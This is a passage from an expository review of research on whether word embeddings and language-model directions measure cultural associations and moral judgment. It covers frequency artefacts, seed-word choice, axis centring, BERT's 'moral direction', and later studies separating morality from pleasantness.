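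Grand and colleagues tested embeddings on more ordinary subjects than stereotypes. They paired nine categories, including animals, cities, clothing and professions, with features such as size, cost, danger and intelligence. This gave 52 combinations, and 25 people rated the items in each. The median correlation between the human ratings and the embeddings was 0.47, and their order matched for 65% of pairs of items, where guessing would give 50%.

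The correlations with people's ratings varied widely around the median, from 0.94 for sorting first names by gender to -0.15 for sorting cities by cost. The raters agreed closely with each other in most of the experiments, and their disagreements don't explain most of the failures. People seem to know some things that this method can't recover from text. Perhaps writers rarely mention whether a city is expensive, or mention it in ways that don't bring its name near "cheap" or "costly". The errors in the city scores would not have been apparent without the ratings.

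### Which beliefs come through?

The most systematic comparison with surveys is Joseph and Morgan's *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (2020). They asked 247 Americans about 57 identities, such as "nurse", "senator", "toddler" and "thug", with 15 people rating each one on 17 dimensions of social meaning. Three were the standard dimensions of feeling in social psychology: good or bad, powerful or powerless, and active or inactive. The others were age, gender, five racial and ethnic groups, and how strongly each identity brought to mind institutions such as family, politics or medicine. They tried to recover the average answers from twelve publicly available embeddings, using several lists of opposites and several formulas, and did the same for three older survey datasets.

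The average correlation across all these combinations was 0.32. Joseph and Morgan conclude that the measurements can be trusted "at least on average", which is fair if it means that associations in text usually match the direction of people's beliefs. But a correlation of 0.32 is only modest support for relying on a single measurement.

They also looked at specific beliefs, such as how old people think a "boy" is. For each belief, they took the identities that respondents had clearly placed above or below it and measured the share that the embedding put on the correct side, which averaged 74.9%. That figure is somewhat inflated because they had used the survey results to choose the best embedding, word list and formula for each dimension. A historian studying the 1920s would have no survey to guide that choice. No embedding was best for every dimension, and nine of the twelve were best for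 at least one. The choice of words can also matter a great deal. For gender, building the axis from the words on the survey's own scale instead of "he" and "she" lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

Even so, accuracy depended more on the dimension being measured than on the method. The embeddings matched the survey best on links to institutions, and they did better on good-bad and powerful-powerless than on active-inactive. They did well on gender and badly on race, although both are among the first things people notice about each other. Joseph and Morgan attribute these differences to how much the identities vary on each dimension in the survey, a spread that had a 0.91 correlation with accuracy across the dimensions. Respondents placed "nurse", "boss" and "brother" far apart on gender, but gave most identities a fairly similar racial make-up. When the true differences are small, noise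 in the vectors can easily hide them.

The poor result for race therefore doesn't show that embeddings contain few racial associations. Joseph and Morgan suggest that a list of heavily racialised identities with no strong link to gender might have reversed the ranking. The survey by Kozlowski and colleagues gives this some support. They had chosen words that differed widely, and race reached 0.75 in the news embedding, though only 0.27 in the one trained on books. A race axis is also harder to build because "black" and "white" are ordinary words for colours.

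The spread matters for single beliefs as well. Embeddings ranked the most extreme beliefs almost perfectly but were erratic near the middle of a scale. For example, they correctly ranked "thug" and "criminal" as identities that respondents associated with Black Americans, but did badly with "liberal", and Joseph and Morgan couldn't explain why. Grand and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. In the 32 experiments where their method had clearly worked, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. People also agreed slightly less about the remaining items, which may account for the drop.

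If moral beliefs behave like beliefs about identities, an embedding should be most accurate on matters where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether murder is worse than rudeness, and least accurate on matters such as euthanasia, where an average hides disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's ratings to be weakest on these divisive matters too, which is where a second source of evidence would be most useful.

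### Knowing an association and endorsing it

Together, these comparisons are good evidence that embeddings capture associations that many people share. The agreement with surveys holds across different embeddings, word lists and groups of respondents, and for subjects as different as the size of animals and the social class associated with sports. Because most of the surveys asked about associations, this agreement gives embeddings convergent validity only as a measure of associations.

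Kozlowski and colleagues asked people to rate a steak from "very working class" to "very upper class". Someone who detests snobbery and someone who enjoys it could both give steak an 80. Joseph and Morgan asked what percentage of people with a given identity belonged to each racial group, and the average answer for "thug" was 42.4% Black. Some respondents may have given their own belief and others a stereotype they knew but rejected, and the embedding matches the average in either case.

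The Implicit Association Test is even further from measuring what people endorse, since it is designed to detect associations that people may not be aware of or may disown. Caliskan and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people's scores on the test didn't predict how cooperatively they treated others. But associations do seem to matter in another example they give, a field experiment in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In web text, the same names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. This match is consistent with prejudice influencing both writing and hiring, but it doesn't show that the employers would have defended the preference if someone had pointed it out.

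*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the text version of the test mixes explicit and implicit bias. The vectors move in the same direction whether a writer states that women belong at home or just mentions mothers more often than fathers when describing kitchens. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) applied the test to Wikipedia in 82 languages and web text in 75, and found stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. If the test measured opposition to women's careers, those countries would probably show weaker stereotypes.

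Axes such as good-bad look more promising, because calling something good is at least a step towards approving of it. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* placed 20 social groups, including Christians, Muslims and the unemployed, on such an axis, based on 600 billion words of online text. It also scored the groups for warmth and competence. An influential theory of stereotypes predicts that these two should be unrelated or even opposed, since people often see a group as kind but incapable or the reverse. In the embedding, groups that scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other, as they did in implicit tests. That may be a real feature of people's unspoken associations, but it could also happen if both axes partly measured whether writers say nice things about a group.

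A word can also score badly because it names a crime or because it names a misfortune, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The list of unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues took from the original psychological test includes "murder" and "hatred", but also "cancer", "poverty" and "divorce". People who endorse the right to divorce may well agree that divorce is unpleasant, so a bad score doesn't show that they think it is wrong.

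## When does an embedding measure the wrong thing?

A word can also get a negative score simply because it is rare. Using tweets from American cities, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues showed that this can mislead anyone who uses embeddings to compare prejudice between places (*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, 2022).

### How name counts passed for prejudice

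The team collected 1.12 billion tweets posted between 2010 and 2014 from 214 US metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding from scratch, so the team trained one word2vec model on about a million tweets, with an equal number from each area, and then trained it further on 500,000 tweets from a single area to pick up local usage. They did this five times for every area and averaged the results. They ran the association test on each local model, using the same names and pleasant and unpleasant words as Caliskan and colleagues. A higher score meant that Black names were closer to unpleasant words and white names to pleasant ones.

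They compared these scores with five other measures of each area. Two came from visitors to a public website: their average result on the Implicit Association Test, and how much more warmly they said they felt towards white people than Black people. Two came from surveys of white residents about racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action. The fifth was residential segregation. Each number in the table is the change in that measure, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the text score, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

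| Outcome | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Racial resentment | -0.19 | -0.10 | -0.09 (n.s.) | -0.05 (n.s.) |
| Opposition to affirmative action | -0.23 | -0.18 | -0.12 (n.s.) | -0.08 (n.s.) |
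| Residential segregation | -0.19 | -0.12 | -0.12 (n.s.) | -0.12 (n.s.) |

The implicit bias result looks like a successful validation. The standard controls for poverty, education, population size and density, rural households and region hardly changed the coefficient.

But three of the five correlations had the wrong sign from the start. Areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment had *lower* anti-Black scores in their tweets. The team then also controlled for distinctively Black names as a share of all mentions of the test's names in an area's tweets. The coefficient for implicit bias fell to 0.06, and none of the five correlations remained significant.

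Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to word frequency. Embeddings tend to put frequent words in one part of the space and rare words in another, and people use positive words more often than negative ones. A rare word therefore tends to end up nearer the negative words, whatever people say about it. Where few Black Americans live, few tweets mention distinctively Black names, so the embedding places those names closer to "unpleasant" and the score rises, even if nobody in the area has written anything hostile.

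This may also explain the mixed signs. If the score is high wherever few Black people live, it will correlate with anything that depends on the size of the Black population. The implicit and explicit averages include Black respondents, who presumably lower them in areas where many Black people live, while the surveys of resentment and affirmative action include only white respondents.

The evidence is stronger for some outcomes than others. For segregation, the coefficient is -0.12 with the standard controls and remains -0.12 when name frequency is included; only its uncertainty changes. The effects of the Black share of the population and the frequency of Black names are also hard to separate, because one explains over half the variation in the other. Even so, a simple count of names could stand in for the embedding score, which lacked discriminant validity because it depended on how often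 people mentioned the names.

### Similarity without meaning

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of frequency by randomly shuffling all the words of English Wikipedia. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context, so an embedding trained on the shuffled text should make all pairs of words about equally similar. Instead, frequent words came out similar to each other. This happened with word2vec, GloVe and fastText (a relative of word2vec that also uses parts of words), and with all 78 combinations of settings they tried.

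They then randomly deleted sentences containing "he" from the real Wikipedia until the word's count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while "she" still occurred more than three million times. Random deletion doesn't change how the remaining sentences describe men, so a good measure of gender associations should have given much the same results. In GloVe, frequent words moved towards "she", now the more frequent pronoun, and rare words moved towards "he". "War" and "battle" became more female than "hostess", and "lioness" became more male than "wrestler". The same thing happened on a scale from "rich" to "poor".

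An axis from good to bad could have the same error, since "good" is a much more common word than "bad". Some acts might score well partly because people often write about them.

### Choosing the words

Every axis and association test depends on its seeds, the words a researcher picks to represent each end. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed that by deliberately choosing the male and female seeds, someone can make a given word score as either more male or more female than another. They also point out that the test is only fair if the seeds at both ends are equally frequent. The problem often goes unnoticed because "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies.

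Researchers can choose bad seed words without meaning to. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers and found some that could have produced a result by themselves. A list for domestic work included "mom", so women would come out close to domestic work almost by definition. A list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". One pair of lists was supposed to separate Black surnames from white ones, but "Harris" and "Robinson" were on both.

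Suppose a scholar wants to know whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres than in others. To test how much the choice of word list affects the answer, researchers took six lists that published papers had used to represent women. They measured how close each list was to a set of unpleasant words, in reviews of romance novels and in reviews of history and biography. All six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results in the history and biography reviews varied widely. The scholar could therefore have found a large difference between the genres or none, depending on which list they used. Some of this variation is easy to understand, since one list began with "woman", "girl" and "she", and another with the jobs "baker", "counselor" and "nanny".

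How researchers pair the seeds can also affect the result. One common method takes the difference between the vectors in each pair, such as "he" and "she", and finds the single direction that best summarises the differences. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, the clear gender direction disappeared. With words for social class, the shuffled pairs gave a stronger direction than the intended ones. The axes that Kozlowski and colleagues used don't have this weakness because they average the differences, and the average is the same however one pairs the words.

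Seed words are harder to choose for moral values than for gender. Most people would accept "he" and "she" as seeds for gender, but a list of virtues that includes "obedient" would reflect a different moral outlook from one that includes "independent", even before the researcher looks at any text.

### One corpus, many embeddings

Word2vec starts from random vectors, so training it twice on the same text gives two different embeddings. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) defines a word's stability as the overlap between its ten nearest neighbours in one embedding and its ten nearest in another. If six words appear on both lists, the stability is 60%. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) reviews several studies in which the neighbours changed even though the corpus and settings were identical.

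*Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022) found that embeddings became more stable with more training text in every language it covered. For Arabic web pages, stability rose by about 20% between corpora of 10 to 20 million words and corpora of 90 to 100 million. Social scientists often have less text than that because they want to study one newspaper or a period of a few months. Antoniak and Mimno's sample of the *New York Times*, chosen as a realistic example, has about 7 million words.

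Instability is a less serious fault than the frequency effect, because a researcher can retrain the model many times, see how much the score varies, and take an average. The frequency effect pushes the score in the same direction on every run, so averaging doesn't remove it.

### The middle of an axis

Reading the sign of a score as a leaning towards one end of an axis assumes that zero is neutral. Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus tested this assumption for race in *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), published in *Social Science Computer Review*. They built axes from African and European names, then scored 180 everyday words with no obvious racial meaning along those axes. If zero were neutral, the words should have scattered evenly around it.

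In an embedding trained on Wikipedia, web text and news, at least 99% of the words fell on the European side, at an average distance of up to 0.31 from zero. In embeddings of American and South African news, the average was still on the European side but only about 0.04 from zero. The authors connect this with a long-standing argument in sociology that whiteness is an unmarked norm, so writers mention when someone is Black but not when someone is white.

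To see how such a shift can arise, suppose one coordinate reflects how ordinary a word's usual context is, and everyday words score 0.8 on it, European names 0.5 and African names 0.2. Subtracting the African names from the European names gives an axis with 0.3 on that coordinate. This shifts each everyday word by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 towards the European end, regardless of its meaning.

Word frequency is part of the cause here too. When the team switched to rare words, the shift remained strong in the Wikipedia-based embedding, nearly vanished in the South African one, and changed direction for most sets of names in the American one. The five people who rated the everyday words also hardly agreed with each other, so those words may not all have been neutral.

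If all words shift by the same amount, they can still be compared, just as temperatures in Celsius can. But the team found a second asymmetry that does affect comparisons. An axis tends to be more sensitive to differences at one end, usually the end where everyday words are more spread out. This was the African end in the American news embedding and the European end in the South African one. A good-bad axis might also distinguish more sharply among bad acts than among good ones, or put the boundary between good and bad in the wrong place.

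### From scores to behaviour

Engineers have also used the association test to predict whether a system built on an embedding will treat people unequally. One such system works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician. If the system makes more mistakes when such sentences have "she" instead, it is biased.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, trained hundreds of models for this task and for detecting hate speech, in English and Spanish. They raised or lowered the bias in the embeddings and checked whether the systems' bias rose or fell with it. The correlation was moderately high in a handful of conditions, but absent or negative in most.

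Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that tests of bias in embeddings and in the systems built on them often measured different things. For example, a test of how an embedding associates girls with mathematics has little to do with whether a system treats secretaries as women. When they repeated the work with words from the systems' own test material, correlations were moderate to high for some measures of the systems' bias, but still weak or absent for others. The mismatch therefore explains some of the earlier failure to find correlations, but probably not all of it.

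For these reasons, a score computed from a system's vectors is weak evidence about what the system will do. They don't count directly against using embeddings to study culture, where the text itself is the object of study.

### Testing the test on readers

Defenders of the method can point to its record of agreement with outside data. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* reviews this record for social psychologists, and *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* cites it as evidence that the measures are stable and predict external facts. After the study of American cities, though, prediction alone is not very reassuring, because the score there did predict implicit bias.

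*Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* therefore reports an experiment on whether the scores match what readers take from a text. The researchers started from almost 700,000 German news articles that Müller and colleagues had analysed in a 2023 study. They chose Italians as the group to study, because the earlier analysis had found the coverage of them balanced. They then assembled pairs of sentences that link a group to an emotion indirectly. In one pair, the first sentence mentions an Italian actor who keeps personal matters private, and the second describes another actor's performance as admirable. One package of 347 pairs linked Italians to admiration in this way, a second linked them to fear, and a third did neither. (There were too few suitable sentences for fear, so the team borrowed some about Spaniards and changed the nationality.)

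Researchers removed all existing mentions of Italians from the corpus, inserted one package of about 300 mentions, and trained a GloVe model on the result. That is too few mentions for a stable vector, so they repeated this a hundred times per package. The median scores came out in the expected order, with admiration highest and fear lowest.

Then 1,937 people each read 50 sentences from one of the packages and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians. Their ratings mostly followed the embedding's scores. Which package people read explained about 20% of the variation in how positive they found the portrayal, 21% in how much admiration they saw and 16% in how much fear. Contrary to one prediction, people who read the admiration package saw as much fear of Italians in it as people who read the neutral package saw in theirs. The scale puts fear and admiration at opposite ends, but readers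 saw them as only partly opposite.

This is better evidence than another correlation would be. The three packages mentioned Italians about equally often, so word frequency can't explain the differences between them, and the scores reflected content. However, the team used an embedding to choose the sentences, which favours clear cases, and they tested sentences about only one group, on readers who were mostly well educated. They also note that their design can't show whether the size of a gap in the scores matches the size of the gap for readers. Like the surveys of associations, the experiment doesn't show what anyone believes. It validates the scores only as a description of texts.

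### Correcting an axis with ratings

Another response is to repair the axis. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, combine seeds with people's ratings of some of the words. They look for the direction f that makes this sum as small as possible:

α × Σ(w·f − cy − b)² + (1 − α) × (1 − cos(f, d))

In the first part, w is a word's vector, y is its average rating, and c and b are constants that convert ratings to the scale of the embedding. This part is small when the words' positions along f match their ratings. The second part is small when f points the same way as d, the ordinary axis built from seeds. The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The best version also adds the seeds to the rated words and gives them extreme ratings.

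They tried this on the animals, cities, clothes and other items from Grand and colleagues' study, testing it on words whose ratings they had held back. With GloVe vectors, the ordinary axis put 64% of word pairs in the right order, and the corrected axis put 80% in the right order. The correction helped most where the ordinary axis was worst. For sports ranked by speed, accuracy rose from 46%, slightly worse than guessing, to 78%. For first names ranked by gender, it stayed at 87%. The correction slightly lowered accuracy with GloVe when words were ranked by how formal or complex they are, where the ordinary axis already did well.

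Using ratings without seed words scored only 54%. Most lists had about 50 words, and each vector has 300 numbers, so some direction will fit almost any set of ratings. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by assigning the ratings to the wrong words and still getting a perfect fit every time. A perfect fit to the ratings is therefore no evidence that an embedding contains the rated property.

The correction creates a problem for anyone measuring values, because an axis fitted to ratings is no longer independent of the raters. If it later agrees with similar people, that is weaker evidence that it is accurate. Erk and Apidianaki worked with properties like size and danger, and they warn that in social science the raters may be biased. If raters thought divorce was wrong, the corrected axis would move towards their view, even if the writers of the corpus disagreed.

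### Checks for a new study

A study that measures culture with embeddings can guard against most of these faults, though few of the checks are routine yet.

1. Publish the seeds, with the reasons for choosing them, and repeat the analysis with other lists. Antoniak and Mimno released their 178 lists for this purpose.

2. Report how often every seed and every word of interest occurs. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing seeds of similar frequency, or duplicating texts that contain the rarer ones until the counts match. Retraining on a shuffled copy of the corpus is a useful extra test, because any pattern that remains has nothing to do with meaning.

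3. Train the model many times and report the spread. In *Word Embeddings* (2020), two separate sets of 16 runs gave nearly the same picture of which words were stable, with correlations above 0.92, so 16 runs may be enough.

4. Find out where neutral words fall before interpreting the sign of a score, and measure closeness to each end separately. It also helps to rebuild the axis from random subsets of the seeds, as Ohamadike and colleagues did a thousand times. *Anchoring race*, an earlier study of theirs, offers statistics for judging whether a set of names gives a consistent axis. By those statistics, African and European names worked better than American ones.

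5. Compare the scores with people's answers on several related questions, and state the expected direction of each result in advance. A wrong sign should count as a failure even if other results look good. The comparison should control for word frequency as well as the usual social variables.

6. If the conclusion is about how an AI system will behave, test the system's behaviour directly.

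## Can one direction in a language model rate right and wrong?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt extended the good-bad axis from single words to whole phrases. BERT's scores for "killing time" and "killing people" come from this work, which was the first to report a "moral direction" in a modern language model.

### From questions to a direction

The group's earlier method, which Jentzsch, Schramowski and others published in 2019 and extended in 2020, didn't use a direction. As Schramowski and colleagues describe it, the researcher turns an act into a question, such as "Should I kill people?", and a sentence encoder gives the whole question a single vector u. The score compares u with the vectors a and b for the answers "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not":

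score = cos(a, u) − cos(b, u)

This score is the same difference of similarities used in the association test, but it compares sentences instead of words. The group averaged it over ten wordings, including "Is it okay to…?", "Is it polite to…?" and "Is it recommended to…?". The method could only rate phrases that fit these templates, so the group looked for a direction that could rate any phrase.

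The researchers started with 64 verbs. About a third were friendly or pleasant, such as "thank", "smile" and "relax", and about a third were harmful, such as "murder", "bully" and "pollute". The rest included "eat", "travel", "lie" and "divorce". The researchers put each verb into question templates ("Should I lie?"), encoded the questions with a version of BERT adapted to sentences, and averaged the resulting vectors for each verb.

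They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out. Suppose four verbs had the vectors (4, 1), (4, -1), (-4, 1) and (-4, -1). The vectors differ much more in the first coordinate than in the second, so the first principal component is (1, 0). The squared distances from the centre add up to 64 along this direction and 4 along the other, so the first component explains 64/68, or 94%, of the variance.

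For the 64 verbs, the first component explained only 25.64% of the variance, but scores on the second and third components had almost no correlation with people's judgments (0.03 and -0.01). Schramowski and colleagues therefore used the first component as the moral direction m. Before rescaling, the score of a new phrase with vector u is u·m.

Principal component analysis uses no labels, so nobody told the program which verbs were good. But it finds the largest difference among the points it gets, and in a list made up mostly of kind and violent verbs, that is likely to be the difference between kindness and violence. To see how much the list mattered, the team drew three random sets of 64 from the thousand most common English verbs. The first component then explained only 14-15% of the variance, and its correlations with people's judgments were 0.64, 0.60 and -0.01, compared with 0.78 for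 the chosen verbs. The result therefore depended partly on the researchers' choice of verbs, though two of the random sets still gave a direction with some relation to right and wrong. It mattered less which clearly good and bad verbs they chose, since a second list that shared no verbs with the first gave a component that correlated with the original at 0.92.

### Where BERT's scores went wrong

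The correlation was 0.78 with the answers of the 29 students and 0.79 with those of the 234 online participants. Both are high, but the test was fairly easy. Many of the phrases contained verbs the team had chosen for being extreme, and extreme items tend to raise a correlation, as they did for word embeddings. Nearly all the phrases also used verbs from the list used to compute the direction.

Individual phrases show some large errors:

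| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my guests | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | -0.2 | -0.7 | -0.6 |
| Eating meat | -0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | -0.7 | -1.0 | -0.7 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | -0.7 | -0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT scored eating meat almost the same as eating humans. It also scored greeting guests far above helping old people, a ranking few moral traditions would accept. The highest-scoring verbs were "congratulate", "compliment", "welcome" and "smile", and the lowest included "kill", "slaughter" and "destroy". The direction may run from violence to friendliness, with "meat" scoring badly because the word is associated with slaughter. This explanation fits most of these results, but it is a guess from a handful of phrases.

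The two groups of people also disagreed about meat and guns, so some phrases had no single human answer to match. A separate question is whether models trained on languages other than English have a similar direction.

A harder test used ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* to measure how well models predict common moral judgments. One of its tasks covers commonsense morality, meaning what people would say someone clearly should not have done. Schramowski and colleagues extracted 966 pairs of sentences that differ slightly in wording, such as firing a gun at a paper target and firing it at a person. The acceptable sentence scored higher along the direction in 84.16% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Because the test used whole sentences written by other people, it is better evidence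 than the correlations that the direction extends beyond the verbs used to find it.

### One component for wellbeing

Two years later, researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR AI tried something similar with a newer model (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*). They used a different ETHICS task, called "utilitarianism" after the moral theory that only wellbeing matters in itself. It contains about 23,000 pairs of everyday scenarios, and the model has to pick the more pleasant scenario in each pair. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and its bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums.

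The team ran the scenarios through several models that turn text into vectors, and took the first principal component of those vectors. For this component, they used the labelled examples only to decide which end was pleasant and where to put the dividing line. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the component picked the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of test pairs. A BERT model that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained directly on the task had reached 74.6%.

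Some of the prompts that the team put around the scenarios asked how pleasant they were, which could have helped make pleasantness the largest difference in the vectors. But in a later technical report, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) reported 73.9% for the same model with only the bare scenario. They acknowledged that the dataset still provided a kind of supervision. Its writers had built it around differences in pleasantness, so pleasantness was a likely candidate for the largest difference, as kindness and violence were in the list of verbs.

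A single direction also left out much of the relevant information in the model. A classifier that used 300 components reached 81.84% accuracy, and the report cites a study in which GPT-4 reached 88% by answering suitably worded questions. The single component showed that the model held the information in a simple form, but these other methods were more accurate.

In the online discussion of the 2023 study, a commenter objected that the result had little to do with human values, because the dataset captures what a very simple pleasure-seeker would prefer and people care about much besides pleasure. The commenter saw no reason to expect a language model to lack such a concept, and thought finding it was about as relevant to values as predicting how long people will watch Netflix. Others added that the hard part of alignment is getting an AI system to care about what people want, since a capable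 system will know it anyway.

The team replied that they would rather test what models understand than argue about what to expect. Their larger models had generally done better, but the trend was not clear enough to forecast how good future models would be. They considered it an open question whether a model's knowledge of wellbeing is robust enough for another system to pursue as a goal. They had stopped the project once GPT-4 made it obvious that such knowledge improves with scale.

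This reply justifies running the experiment but doesn't address the complaint about what the experiment measured. Hendrycks and colleagues told the scenario writers to rank their scenarios by how pleasant they were "for the person in the scenario", from the viewpoint of a typical American. In one example, learning on your birthday that you have cancer is ranked as more pleasant than learning it on your wedding day. Nobody in either scenario has done anything right or wrong. The 2024 report acknowledges that the dataset gives a narrow view of both wellbeing and ethics.

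### Morality or pleasantness?

The same doubt applies to BERT's direction. Its positive verbs included "relax", "enjoy" and "celebrate", which are pleasant but not especially virtuous, and nearly all its negative verbs were both unpleasant and wrong. The 966 pairs don't resolve this doubt, because a sentence about shooting a person is both more unpleasant and more immoral than one about shooting a paper target.

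The direction's one practical use doesn't show that it rates right and wrong either. Schramowski and colleagues used it to filter the output of GPT-2, an older text generator, by removing words that would lower a sentence's score too far. They gave GPT-2 toxic (rude or hateful) openings and had it continue each one several times. With the filter, the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 71% to 31%. But a filter that only detected unpleasant text would presumably have helped too.

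The people's answers weren't purely moral judgments either, which further weakens the comparison with the scores. The students gave "having savings" 1.0, so practically all of them said yes. Saving money is sensible, but few people would call someone without savings immoral. "Should I…?" covers prudence and manners as well as morality, so a direction that mixed all three could match the answers well.

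A test that could separate morality from pleasantness needs acts and events for which they come apart:

| | Pleasant for the person | Unpleasant for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Cooking for a lonely friend | Donating a kidney to a stranger |
| Wrong | Enjoying a holiday on stolen money | Getting hurt in a fight one started |
| Neither | Winning a raffle | Losing a wallet |

A moral direction should give both acts in the top row high scores and both acts in the middle row low scores, and it should hardly distinguish winning a raffle from losing a wallet. A direction for pleasantness should put everything in the left column above everything in the right. With enough examples, a researcher can have people rate each one separately for morality M and pleasantness P, then fit

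score = a + bM + cP

If c is close to zero, the direction has discriminant validity against pleasantness. If b and c are about equal, the direction measures something more like general goodness. In most existing test sets, M and P rise and fall together, so we can't tell from the data which one produces the score.

### Later tests

An early test of this kind had discouraging results. *Value as Semantic Embedding*, presented at a 2023 workshop, looked for moral value and selfish pleasure in embeddings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Both were separate from an unrelated control property, but they were "deeply entangled" with each other. For example, "winning the lottery" got a high moral score and "losing my wallet" got a low one.

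Models' answers show a similar pattern. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding positive emotions to a situation made most models rate it more morally acceptable, and adding negative emotions made them rate it less acceptable. Smaller models shifted more than larger ones, and two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, were less sensitive than the rest. Only one of the human annotators showed the full pattern that most models did. This suggests that the models' ratings depend more on emotional tone than people's do, though it is evidence about the models' answers, not about any particular direction inside them.

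Other kinds of "good" can get mixed up with morality. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very moral to very immoral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set kept the acts but mentioned an irrelevant object of varying price, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. People's ratings of morality and grammar were nearly unrelated (correlation 0.05).

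In many models, morality affected the ratings of grammar and price, but not the reverse. The moral ratings from Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and hardly depended on grammar. But its grammar ratings depended on morality. On a scale from -10 to 10, it gave a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop -3.77 for grammar, and one about spending retirement savings on clean water 9.29. Its estimates of the objects' prices had a correlation of 0.73 with how moral the act was and no more than 0.30 with the real price. The largest commercial models didn't show this confusion in their ratings.

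The activations showed the same one-sided pattern. Cho and colleagues made a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for 48 bad acts from the average for 48 good ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, a sentence's position along this direction depended on how moral the act was, not on the grammar or the price. Reversing this part of the activations raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55, so moral content had been interfering with the ratings. Base models had the same overlap in their activations, so post-training isn't needed to produce it. The team suspects the overlap comes from the many uses of the word "good" in ordinary text.

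These results give the moral direction discriminant validity against grammar and price. Pleasantness is a more plausible alternative explanation, and the experiment wasn't designed to test it, but the choice of examples may have helped separate it from morality. One of the good acts was smuggling water into a war-torn city at the risk of being shot, which is unpleasant. Contrasts that use such acts should depend less on pleasantness than contrasts between smiling and murder.

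The most carefully controlled evidence comes from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), which tested 14 open models with 227 pairs of phrases, each with a better and a worse version. In some pairs the difference was moral (comforting or mocking a crying child). In others it concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence (verifying a surprising statistic or simply trusting it). A third group described things, such as a harvest after good or bad weather, and involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the team dropped any pair that the raters hadn't clearly seen as intended.

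The team computed a direction from each kind of pair, pointing from the worse versions to the better ones. The direction from moral pairs and the direction from the other norms (prudence, manners, taste and evidence) had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94, or angles of about 44 to 20 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to 90 degrees apart. The team then added the direction from the other norms, which they had built without any moral examples, to the models' activations. In all 14 models, this steering raised the ratings of moral acts, other conduct and things like harvests.

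They also compared 58 pairs of phrases in which something good or bad happens to someone, such as winning or losing a raffle. They copied the output of attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier words to later ones, from the better version of a phrase into the worse one and measured how far the model's verdict moved. In each model, they had already identified ten heads using moral phrases. Those heads accounted for as large a share of the shift in the verdict for the raffle pairs as for judgments of non-moral conduct. When the word "morally" was in the prompt, the share for the raffle pairs was about a tenth smaller. Only language models had checked the raffle pairs, so this comparison is slightly less reliable than the main one.

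These results suggest that the most prominent direction in these models represents how good something is in general, with moral goodness as one kind among several. The direction also responds to manners and sound reasoning, so "pleasantness" is too narrow a description. The evidence comes from short English phrases and models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. BERT wasn't one of the models tested, but its verb lists and its scores for savings and greetings fit the same account.

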